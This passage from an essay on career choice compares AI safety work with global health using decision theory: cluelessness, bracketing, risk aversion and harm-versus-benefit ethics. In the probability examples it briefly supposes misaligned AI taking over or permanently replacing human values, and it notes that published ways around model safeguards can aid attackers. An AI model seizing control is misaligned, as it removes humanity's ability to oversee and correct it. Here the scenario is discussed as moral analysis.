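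It could therefore be impossible to say whether even completely successful safety work does more good than harm. In an invented example, a project is certain to cut the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 100, a future under human control is worth somewhere between −20 and 60, and a future under AI control somewhere between −40 and 30. The project's value is 1% of the difference between the two, so it could be anywhere from −0.5 to +1.

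DiGiovanni makes a similar calculation for research on AI control. He supposes that the research could change the chance that AI permanently replaces human values by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He says he pulled these numbers "out of thin air", which he thinks is the point, since nobody has grounds for a narrower range. But ranges this wide guarantee the conclusion that the sign is unclear. In a later defence of work on the long-term future, which DiGiovanni quotes, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill say that no reasonable probabilities would imply that efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, the sign is positive. It could still be unclear whether these efforts do more good per dollar than nets, because 0.001 lives per $100 is $100,000 per life, about 18 times the cost of saving a life with nets.

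### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni's main argument is about unawareness, which means not having thought of a possible outcome at all, or having thought of it only in vague terms. Someone who rolls a die doesn't know which number will come up but can list all six. Someone who considers the future of AI can't list the outcomes, and even a familiar one such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers worlds that differ enormously in value. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

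1. To prefer one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds, a person needs reason to expect that they would rate it higher if they could add up all the possible consequences.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is too coarse.

He concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one act to another.

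DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown possibilities cancel out here the way they do for the old lady, because discovering one possibility should change what we expect of the rest. If people who study AI keep finding considerations that reverse their view of a project, they should expect to find more, but they can't say whether those will count for or against the project. The possibilities people notice also aren't a random sample, because people think of reasons that fit their eagerness to act or their fear of doing harm.

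The history of AI safety gives this some support. Many who worked on RLHF did not foresee how much it would help companies sell chatbots within a few years. But premise 3 covers every act and every consequence, so examples of surprise are far from enough to establish it. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement where they understand how something works and have succeeded at similar tasks before. Some AI projects come close to meeting that standard for their effects over a few years, but none does for effects over a billion years.

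### Jesse Clifton's decision

At least one leader in the field has changed jobs because of arguments like these. Jesse Clifton ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), mostly from advanced AI. He stepped down as executive director in January 2025, according to the center's review of that year. Clifton, Cook and Taylor (2025) explain in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work intended to reduce s-risks, as measured by the total suffering it can be expected to prevent. He also thought it plausible that the same was true of attempts to improve total welfare in general.

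He stayed at the Center part-time to help with the transition and, rather than moving to global health, took a part-time job at the funder Polaris Ventures, where he would lead animal welfare grantmaking and help with AI grants. He thought his overall moral views were more likely to favour animal welfare than his previous work, but was "not confident" that cluelessness didn't undermine this judgement too.

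Clifton had spent six years on s-risks, thought they were the most important thing in the world to work on, and described a sense of loss at changing course, so he had little motive to find the argument convincing. The other members of the conceptual research team came to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board heard the same arguments and disagreed. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over from him, wrote that they took cluelessness seriously but were still convinced the work should continue.

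### Whether cluelessness favours global health

Clifton's doubt about animal welfare applies equally to malaria nets. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for each critically ill child. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about the total good, has imprecise probabilities and follows the usual rule for choosing with them need not prefer the nets, even though almost anyone would say that the nets do more good.

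His argument relies on tiny changes in the risk of extinction mattering a great deal. He cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies a future of at least ten million billion lives. The donor who saves 70 lives over a career would do more harm than good if the donations also raised the risk by more than seven in a million billion. Saving lives affects population, economic growth, technology and the environment, any of which could move the risk by that much in either direction. If the range of reasonable probabilities includes both an increase and a decrease of that size, neither charity is better than the other.

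For someone choosing a career, this damages the objection as much as the advice it criticises. The second premise, that other careers are reliably beneficial, fails once we count all future effects. The case for AI work is no stronger, because, as Mogensen points out, nobody has good evidence that attempts to shape the far future achieve their aims. He also doubts that his rule would make such work obligatory. Both careers are then permissible, as is almost any other choice.

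Mogensen admits that he can't prove that a rational person's range must be wide enough to support this conclusion, and relies on the intuition that it should be. He is even inclined to believe that the usual rankings of causes are correct, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

A commenter on the announcement of Clifton's departure suggested avoiding this problem by assuming that an act's effects are negligible after 100 years or so. This would restore the case for malaria nets, whose benefits come quickly. But Greaves's example of the old lady shows that actual effects don't shrink with time, so the commenter needs to show that expected effects do. That is especially hard to show for extinction, because it is permanent.

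### Setting aside the effects we are clueless about

Many people feel that they should give to the malaria charity anyway, because they know how nets help children and have no idea how nets will affect the year 3000. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, 2025) turns this intuition into a theory. Bracketing means setting aside the effects a person is clueless about and choosing based on the rest.

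They illustrate it with a simplified version of Mogensen's case:

1. Nets give one child 10 units of benefit. A wish gives another child 1 unit.
2. Future generations lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources, and gain 50 if it doesn't.
3. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish. If the donor pays for nets, it is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8.
4. The wish has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. Nets have an expected value between 15 and −60, so neither option is better.
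5. The donor is clueless only about future generations. Without them, nets win by 10 to 1.

The obvious way to do this is to consider each affected person separately and drop everyone for whom the better option is unclear. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) discusses this version as a person-centred response to cluelessness. Kollin and colleagues reject it because it can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose option A gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Carl, while option B gives nothing to Ann and 20 to whichever man would get nothing under A. If nobody can say which man that is, the better option is unclear for both Bob and Carl. Dropping them leaves only Ann, who does better under A. But B always produces 20 units in total, and A only 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore look for the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better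 overall. Here the largest group is all three people, so they choose B.

They conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes, because people are generally more clueless about the far future. This doesn't automatically favour global health over AI safety, since an AI catastrophe could kill people alive today. The break-even figures for AI careers counted only those eight billion people, so setting aside future generations leaves the figures unchanged. If the chance of helping people alive today is between 0.52 and 0.6, an AI career with an upside of 10,000 lives still beats saving 200 lives through global health.

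Bracketing favours nets if the range for people now alive is 0.4 to 0.6. The same AI career would then change each person's risk of dying by no more than 0.25 in a million, up or down. In GiveWell's example for Uganda, nets cut a young child's risk of dying by about 0.33 percentage points a year. The children who would get nets are clearly better off if the person chooses global health, and no group is clearly better off if the person chooses the AI career. Whether the objection succeeds under bracketing therefore depends on how clueless we are about the next few decades, and the case for cluelessness is weakest for that period.

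Even for nets, bracketing may give no answer. Someone might be sure that nets help children and harm the farmed animals those children later eat, but have no idea how to weigh the benefit against the harm. One of the largest groups would then count in favour of nets and another against them, and in that case Kollin and colleagues' theory doesn't rank the options.

It can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, because each comparison sets aside different people. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time might make a series of trades that left them worse off than when they started. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out any plan that involves choosing a clearly worse option, then comparing the remaining plans as wholes instead of step by step. They aren't confident that this is the best solution, particularly when people can gather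 information that would change what they are clueless about.

It is also unclear what to bracket. Many future people will exist only under one of the options, so it is hard to say which option is better for them. Kollin and colleagues suggest that bracketing regions of space and time might work better. That makes the theory easier to apply, but it is odd for a moral choice to depend on how someone draws the regions.

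Bracketing is a moral theory, not a way to estimate which act does the most good. If people set aside effects far larger than the ones they count, they learn very little about the total effect. People who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, including future generations, may see no reason to adopt bracketing.

### The case for a best guess

The main alternative is to reject imprecise probabilities and make a best guess about everything, however uncertain. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) discusses this approach under the name "running the numbers", which means estimating each option's total value and choosing the option with the highest. Greaves thinks this approach may turn out to be right, while Mogensen calls it naive.

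Supporters point out that people have to choose something, and that acting on a best guess seems better than acting on none. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose isn't a reason to prefer either option. According to DiGiovanni's summary, Lewis also thinks that people's judgements about what does good are at least slightly better than chance, and that this is enough to rank any two options. If so, odds of 51/49 are enough to justify a choice. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has checked such judgements against the total consequences, so they might reflect shared biases instead.

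Everyday decisions provide another argument for best guesses. Greaves observes that people choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also have reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept that and decide. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* similarly argued that cluelessness would apply to decisions about one's own interests. The comparison is more helpful for AI projects with goals a few years away than for the far future, because people can learn from friends who took the degree, but nobody has seen how a civilisation turns out.

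The rule for imprecise probabilities can allow a person to turn down a guaranteed profit. Mogensen discusses a pair of bets on an uncertain event. One pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The other pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the probability of the event is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet could have a positive or a negative expected value, so the rule allows a person to turn down both. People can avoid this by considering the bets together, much as Kollin and colleagues compare whole plans.

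It is harder to say where the range of reasonable probabilities ends. If the lowest reasonable chance of helping is 0.501, an AI career has positive expected value, but if it is 0.499, the sign is undetermined. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp boundary between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities, so the most extreme and least plausible ones shouldn't decide the result. It also argues that the rule gives highly implausible verdicts in cases involving torture. These are serious difficulties, but a single best guess is no less arbitrary when someone who says 51% could as easily have said 49%.

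Best guesses about a career's effects over the next 30 years are easier to defend, because people can base them on what happened to earlier projects. There is no such record for effects over a billion years, and a 51% probability that those effects are good may reflect little more than optimism. DiGiovanni notes that someone who is clueless about the total consequences can still act on other values, such as compassion or a rule against dishonesty. They could choose a career for those reasons.

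## Whether to be averse to making no difference or doing harm

One reason to turn down an AI risk career despite its higher expected value is difference-making risk aversion, which means giving extra weight to avoiding outcomes in which one's own action achieves nothing or does harm.

A person is averse to risk in some quantity if they prefer a guaranteed amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Here the quantity is the difference they make compared with doing nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with aversion to risk in how good the world is overall. The two attitudes can support opposite choices about AI.

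### The same caution applied to the world and to oneself

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a formula that works for both attitudes. If an option has three possible outcomes, with values u₁, u₂ and u₃ from worst to best and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its risk-weighted value is:

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

The function R turns the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight. If R(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², a 50% chance of something better gets a weight of 25%, so bad outcomes count for more than they do in expected value.

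Suppose the world is worth 100 if it avoids an AI catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The table uses R(p) = p² and compares three invented projects with doing nothing.

| Project | Expected value | Value to someone averse to bad states of the world | Value to someone averse to making no difference or doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health project that certainly adds 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
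| AI project with a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe | +1 | +1.81 | +0.01 |
| AI project with a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing one | +1 | +1.81 | −1.95 |

Both AI projects raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 91%. Someone who cares about the state of the world therefore values them equally, at 100 × (0.91² − 0.9²) = 1.81, and prefers either one to the health project. The difference-maker is equally cautious and agrees on every probability, but sees the first AI project as a 1% chance of a gain of 100 and weights that gain by 0.01², which makes the project nearly worthless. To the difference-maker, the second AI project looks worse than doing nothing, because its worst outcome is causing the catastrophe.

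Ambiguity aversion, or aversion to unknown probabilities, is a separate attitude. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. One way to model this is to calculate an option's expected value at the most and least favourable probabilities, then give a weight of α to the worse result and 1 − α to the better one. If an AI career's expected value could be anything from −2,000 to +2,000 lives, it beats a global health career that saves 200 only if α is below 0.45. Someone who gives the two extremes equal weight will therefore choose the global health career.

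In *On the desire to make a difference*, a talk about the paper, Greaves used AI safety to illustrate the appeal of this attitude. A donor who is asked how much their money changes the probability of doom might reply, "I kind of feel like I'm making a number up". But the argument works only if the donor dislikes ambiguity about their own effect. The chance of extinction is already highly ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think that safety work makes it more so.

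### How the attitudes rank causes

Laura Duffy compared causes under each attitude in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). Duffy modelled two generic projects to reduce existential risk. The conservative one is more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire, while the risky one does more good on average. In the model, their benefits last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

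The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000 spent. A score of 3 means a benefit of at least 1,000 units, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Units vary between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to failing to prevent a catastrophe, or causing one | Averse to failing to lower the risk, or raising it | Averse to bad states of the world |
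|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, longer benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, longer benefits | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky existential-risk project, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third columns of scores both reflect aversion to making no difference, but they define making a difference in different ways. In one, a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In the other, lowering the probability of a catastrophe is enough, and the model gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of that reduction. The conservative project with longer benefits is worse than nothing under the first definition and the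 best option in the table under the second.

The choice of definition matters a great deal for AI careers. A researcher who certainly cut the risk from 10% to 9% would almost certainly have made no difference by the first definition, but would certainly have made one by the second. Wanting to make a difference is not itself a reason to prefer either definition.

Under the stricter definition, a little caution is enough to rule out existential-risk work. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has the same expected value as saving ten for certain. In Duffy's model, someone who would need at least a 3% chance to give up the certain ten would not fund any of the four existential-risk projects. Such caution also lowers the value of some global health work. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success has about the same expected value as bed nets, but low to moderate aversion cuts its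 value relative to nets by at least half.

Duffy warns that many of the model's inputs are guesses, and it covers small donations, not careers. It is better evidence of how much the choice of attitude matters than of how good any project is. Rethink Priorities has since built another model that scores charitable funds under eight attitudes to risk, and in 2026 it launched a fund that divides donations between causes based on 14 worldviews. Donors can hedge like this more easily than someone who can do only one full-time job at a time.

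### When caution about the world counts against preventing extinction

Aversion to bad states favoured the AI projects in the first example because catastrophe was the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers what follows if humanity could survive in a state worse than extinction. The model has four futures, with values measured in years of extremely happy human life:

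| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A charity lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three futures become more likely in proportion. This has an expected value of about a billion happy years, mostly because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

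Pettigrew then applies Buchak's formula with R(p) = p^1.5. Someone this cautious would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain. The long happy future now gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the long miserable one about 15 in 100 million. Preventing extinction makes both more likely by the same proportion, so it does more harm than good by this measure. The formula also ranks a charity that works for a painless end to humanity above doing nothing. With these numbers, this ranking holds when the exponent is above about 1.4.

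Pettigrew argues that the conclusion might apply even to people who are not risk-averse. He considers a climber leading a roped group of eight. Five would accept the danger of going on and three would not, and the leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that might seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. If most people now and in the future are risk-averse, anyone who acts on their behalf may have to be cautious too.

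Pettigrew stays neutral on what to conclude and does not urge anyone to hasten extinction, noting that many readers will reject the ethical assumptions behind that conclusion. Others could reject Buchak's formula. The result is also sensitive to the numbers chosen. At an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if the happy future is three times as good, for example because art and science are counted as valuable in themselves. At 1.6, the happy future would have to be about nine times as good.

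For someone averse to terrible futures, the value of an AI career depends heavily on which bad outcome the work prevents. They have reason to stop a cruel group from using AI to seize power, since that could make a miserable future less likely, but they might doubt the value of work that only prevents extinction. Neither conclusion depends on whether their own career makes a difference.

### Choosing worse prospects for the world

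Greaves and colleagues object that difference-making risk aversion can lead someone to choose an option that is plainly worse for the world. They use a coin toss, and the same thing happens in this variant:

| Option | World's value if heads | World's value if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 11 | +1 | +1 |
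| B | 11 | 2 | +11 | −8 |

Option B gives the world an even chance of 11 or 2, while option A gives it an even chance of 11 or 1. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer B, since it doesn't matter to them which side of the coin brings the better result. But A always adds 1, while B might subtract 8. With R(p) = p², the difference-maker values A at 1 and B at −8 + 0.25 × 19 = −3.25, and so chooses A.

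Some AI work has a similar pattern. A campaign to slow AI down could do a lot of good if AI would otherwise cause a disaster, and some harm if AI would have been safe. But to dominate a safe alternative the way B dominates A, the campaign would have to make the dangerous world about as good as the safe one would have been. We can't expect any campaign to do that, so the coin example doesn't directly show that turning down AI work is a mistake.

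*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) gives a more general argument. When people are uncertain enough about the value of everything their choice doesn't affect, stochastic dominance supports most of the plausible recommendations of expected value. Compare a certain gain of 1 with an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 1. If the value of the rest of the world is known, neither option dominates. Now suppose that value is uncertain and follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponentially shrinking tails, with an average distance of 10 units from the middle.

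The gamble then gives a better chance than the certain gain of reaching any given level of total value. The chance that the total is at least 2 above the middle is 48.1% with the gamble and 45.2% with the certain gain. Even the chance that the total is more than 30 below the middle is slightly lower with the gamble, at 2.21% compared with 2.25%. If the average distance from the middle is only 5, there is too little uncertainty for the gamble to dominate.

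The effect of one career is tiny compared with the uncertainty about everything else in the world, so the argument could apply to many choices between AI and global health. But it does not show that people should take every long shot. Tarsney presents it partly as a way to avoid the implausible results of maximizing expected value when someone has a minute chance of an enormous gain. An AI career that depends on such a chance might not dominate a health career, even if its expected value is higher.

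### Safe choices that add up to a worse result

The other main objection in *On the desire to make a difference* is that people who each want to be sure of helping can together produce a worse outcome. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. In their example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. If both choose the safe one, they also save four lives but do some harm. Yet each may choose the safe project to be sure of having helped.

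It can happen in larger groups with independent risks. Suppose 100 people each choose between a certain gain of 1 and an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 1. If they all take the certain gain, they gain 100. If they all gamble, they gain 150 on average and have a 97% chance of beating 100. With 1,000 people, the gamblers are almost certain to do better.

A defender could point out that people with entirely good motives can also fail to get the best result together. For example, two friends who want to meet for lunch but can't phone each other may go to different restaurants. Greaves and colleagues answer that the friends fail because of false beliefs, whereas Rio and Renzo could know each other's plans in full and still end up with the worse result. They conclude that Rio and Renzo care too much about their own part in helping, though they concede that the argument isn't conclusive.

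Aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect has the same problem. Suppose two people bet on the same draw from an urn with unknown proportions of black and red balls. One saves lives if the ball is black and the other if it is red, so one of them is certain to save lives. Each might still prefer to bet on an urn with known proportions, even if a win there saves fewer lives. But this aversion need not violate stochastic dominance, so it is slightly easier to defend.

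The same thing can happen within one career. Suppose someone completes 40 independent projects, each offering a choice between a certain 1 and an even chance of +4 or −1. Gambling every time has an 87% chance of achieving more in total than always taking the certain 1. They will still take the certain 1 every time if they want to be sure that each project helps, but may well gamble if they only want to be sure that their career as a whole does. Difference-making risk aversion doesn't specify whether to judge a project, a career or a whole community.

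### Shared assumptions in AI safety

The collective argument assumes that the gambles are independent, or that one person tends to fail when another succeeds. That assumption is often false in AI safety. Many people made the overhang argument for speeding AI up, and many joined frontier companies because they believed that careful developers would make a race safer. If either view is wrong, everyone who relied on it may have done harm.

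Suppose the 100 people share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being right. Each gamble has an 80% chance of success if the assumption is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Each person still has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 1, but the group will probably have either about 80 successes or about 20, rather than about 50.

| How the 100 gambles are related | Total if everyone gambles | Chance of beating the 100 they would gain by playing safe |
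|---|---|---|
| Independent | Usually between 100 and 200 | 97% |
| Partly dependent on a shared assumption | About 300 or about 0 | About 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 400 or −100 | 50% |

The average is 150 in every row, so anyone who goes by expected value should still gamble. But a group of cautious people who all choose global health is no longer almost certain to do worse. The collective argument against difference-making risk aversion is therefore much weaker for people considering joining a crowded approach to AI safety.

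The argument still applies to people who would work on different assumptions from everyone else. One researcher might develop methods that are useful only if powerful AI arrives soon, and another might train specialists who are useful only if it arrives late. They are in much the same position as Rio and Renzo. If both choose safer work because each fears wasting a career, the field will be unprepared whether powerful AI arrives soon or late.

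One response is to be averse to risk in what the whole group achieves. This prevents collective defeat within the group, but Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only Rio and Renzo and not everyone. Once it includes everyone, the concern is hardly about making a difference and is close to an ordinary concern for how the world goes. That broader concern still gives a reason for caution in AI safety, because a field that relies on one mistaken assumption could do large-scale harm.

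### Reasons to care about making a difference

The most practical defence of this aversion is that people know more about their own effects than about the world's total value. A donor can estimate how many children a shipment of bed nets will protect, but not how good the world will be overall. Parents look after their own children partly because they know what those children need, and this may produce more good than if everyone tried to care equally for every child. Similarly, aiming for clearly positive effects might be a good working rule for someone who ultimately cares about the whole world.

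Difference-making risk aversion ignores the situation apart from a bet, but whether caution makes sense depends on that situation. A millionaire has little reason to be cautious about a $10 bet, and someone who already owes more than they can pay may need to take a long shot. A careful person could use the rule only when they are confident that it won't lead them to a dominated option. But if Tarsney is right about uncertainty, they often won't be able to rule that out.

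A more ambitious defence is that making a difference matters in itself. Many people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely by luck. If actual results affect the moral worth of what people do, it makes sense to want one's actions to have good results, not just a good chance of them. Many people also think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same total happiness that gets steadily worse. Perhaps it is likewise good in itself for the world to improve, apart from how good it becomes.

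These intuitions are common but controversial, and they don't clearly support an aversion to risk. Wanting to be the person who helps can also conflict with helping. Greaves and colleagues describe a passer-by who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before a better rescuer can. They also imagine a man who hopes a landslide is severe because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 would die instead of one. An AI researcher who wants above all to have made a difference has a similar reason to hope AI is dangerous.

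The attitude isn't always selfish, though. Someone can object when a stranger moves money from feeding malnourished children to a project with a 99% chance of achieving nothing. They aren't worried about the meaning of their own life, but may think a community should be able to point to people it has helped. That view is easier to defend than a wish for personal credit, but it leads back to judging the combined results of many people's work.

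### Revised versions and what they give up

*Better difference-making views*, an essay sympathetic to the attitude, objects that the standard version treats doing nothing as special. Almost any action could have harmful side effects, however remote, and this version gives them more weight than equally likely benefits. It can therefore recommend doing nothing even when acting would slightly improve the world's prospects. The same problem arises for a career in global health if one counts its unpredictable effects on later generations.

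The essay also points out that difference-making risk aversion may give someone a reason to avoid an AI career but also a reason not to advise others against one. A critic who talks a friend out of an AI career risks doing enormous harm, because the friend might have prevented a catastrophe. This is awkward for the four-step objection, which is meant as advice for many people.

The essay suggests several repairs:

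- **Give less weight to both large gains and large losses.** This removes the bias towards doing nothing, because an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount now counts as neutral. But it treats enormous harms as little worse than large ones, and it can still prefer A to B in the coin example.
- **Match outcomes by rank.** Compare the worst outcome of an action with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and the best with the best. In the coin example, A then adds 1 and 1 while B adds 2 and 1, so B wins. This respects stochastic dominance, but it no longer measures the difference a person makes in the situation they are actually in. It also makes the choice depend on the welfare of people whom no option affects.
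- **Compare each option with every other option.** This gives doing nothing no special status. But whether AI beats global health could then depend on whether a third career is available, even if the person would never choose it.

The last repair can also reverse the advice that made the attitude appealing. Suppose one option saves a life for certain, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives. The long shot will almost certainly save one fewer life than the safe option, but there is a tiny chance that the safe option will save 999,999 fewer than the long shot. Someone averse to large losses may find that second possibility much worse, and so take the long shot. The repairs that best answer the objections therefore tend to weaken the case for global health, or even strengthen the case for AI.

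### Motivation and the choice of a career

People who find these objections convincing may still want to be sure that they helped. Greaves and colleagues suggest that many of them want a meaningful life, which is different from wanting the world to be as good as possible. They don't say this motive is always wrong, but they doubt that it makes sense for someone whose idea of a meaningful life is to do good, since that person would find more meaning in real benevolence than in a "semi-egoistic halfway house".

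This is a strong reply to someone who says that global health does more good because it is safer, but a weaker one to someone who admits that they are partly choosing for themselves. People consider salary, location and family when they choose a job, and wanting to see the results of their work is as respectable a reason. People who choose on this basis should be clear about how much expected good they are giving up.

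Career advisers have less reason to share this preference. An organisation that advises thousands of people can expect independent successes and failures to average out, so it should care more about total results than about whether each person achieves something. It should also worry about mistakes that its advice leads many people to make at once, because these don't average out. Someone who cares a lot about being sure they helped should therefore expect an adviser's ranking to differ from their own, even if they agree on the facts.

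Motivation can also affect how much good a person does. Suppose a global health career would save five lives a year for 40 years, 200 in total. An AI career would save seven a year in expectation, but the person knows they would lose motivation after 20 years without visible success. If they then gave up trying to do good through their work, the AI career would save only 140 lives in expectation. If they moved to global health instead, the total would be 240. Someone who would find it hard to keep going without seeing results has a good reason to choose global health, or an AI role with visible results, even if they aren't averse to risk.

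## Whether risking harm is morally worse than forgoing a benefit

Someone who doesn't mind whether their own career makes a difference may still have a moral reason to avoid AI work. Most people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. In an example by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, and the only quick route is a narrow path with one person on it. Most people think the driver must not run over the one to save the five. If they are right, a career that might cause a catastrophe may need more than a positive expected value to justify it.

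Applied to careers, the argument runs:

1. The moral reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to prevent an equal harm or provide an equal benefit.
2. The same is true of risks, so a chance of causing a harm counts for more than an equal chance of preventing one.
3. An AI risk career has a substantial chance of helping to cause a catastrophe.
4. Someone who turns the career down only allows whatever catastrophe then happens.
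5. So an AI risk career is justified only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by some margin.

The margin matters a great deal. Counting a harm k times as much as an equal benefit works just like making the harm k times as large: the chance of helping must be more than k times the chance of doing harm. If every career does one or the other, that gives:

| How much more harm counts | Chance of helping must be above |
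|---|---|
| No more than benefit | 50% |
| 2 times | 67% |
| 5 times | 83% |
| 100 times | 99% |

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* suggests that benefits two to five times the harm may be enough to justify it when the harm is a side effect. For more serious wrongs, such as violating someone's rights, it reports a rough impression that many people would require benefits about 100 times the harm.

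The view that no benefit could ever justify killing an innocent person is hard to apply to risks, because everyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories which give some reasons infinite weight are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical in such cases. A view that gives finite weight to avoiding harm is easier to defend.

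### The paralysis argument

Giving harms even finitely more weight than benefits may rule out almost every action. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) starts, like Greaves's example of the old lady, from the point that small delays change who is born. One drive to the supermarket leads to the birth of some people who eventually cause fatal accidents, and prevents the birth of others who would have caused them. Over the centuries, the trip may cause thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others.

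For someone who gives harm no extra weight, these unforeseeable deaths and rescues are no reason to stay at home. To test the view that harm does deserve extra weight, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of magic dice. Anyone who rolls them wins $1, but a low roll also saves a stranger's life and a high roll kills a stranger. They think that rolling the dice would clearly be wrong and that driving to the supermarket is a very similar gamble.

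By the same reasoning, ordinary aid work would be worse than doing nothing. Suppose harm counts double, and the benchmark donor saves 70 people through malaria nets but also unforeseeably causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. The donor's score is 70 + 1,000 − 2,000 = −930. Someone who does nothing merely allows deaths and rescues to happen, so they score about zero.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the absurd conclusion that we should do nothing shows that something is wrong with the usual view. They prefer to accept that people should devote their lives to improving the long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction, because only benefits on that scale could outweigh the unforeseeable harms. This would support AI safety careers and forbid most global health work, which is the opposite of the objection's conclusion.

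But their solution doesn't help an AI career that is about as likely to do harm as good. If harm counts double, a career with a 51% chance of gaining B and a 49% chance of losing B is worth 0.51B − 0.98B = −0.47B, and the loss grows with the size of the future at stake.

### Limiting which harms count

Other solutions keep aid work permissible by giving extra weight to fewer kinds of harm. Their effect on AI careers depends on the job, since an engineer might train larger models while a safety researcher might publish methods that other people may misuse.

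The philosopher James Lenman proposed counting only foreseeable harm, which would excuse the supermarket trip. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single probability can separate foreseeable harms from the rest, because a chance small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be far too large to ignore when a million are. The engineer therefore can't dismiss a small chance of contributing to extinction. The engineer could also foresee the danger. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the technology it and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

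How easily a researcher can foresee harm depends on the paper. Someone who publishes a way around a model's safeguards knows that attackers may read it. The researchers who developed RLHF could more plausibly say that they hadn't foreseen the race that followed ChatGPT, but anyone who publishes a similar method today can learn from their example.

Another option is to count only direct harm, and exclude harm that depends on someone else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that an arms trader who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing he will use them to murder civilians, seems to act wrongly even though the dictator does the killing. A long and complicated chain of causes doesn't excuse the harm either. Someone who presses the button on a magician's box, knowing that this will kill a member of the audience, has killed that person even if the box works through millions of mysterious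 mechanisms.

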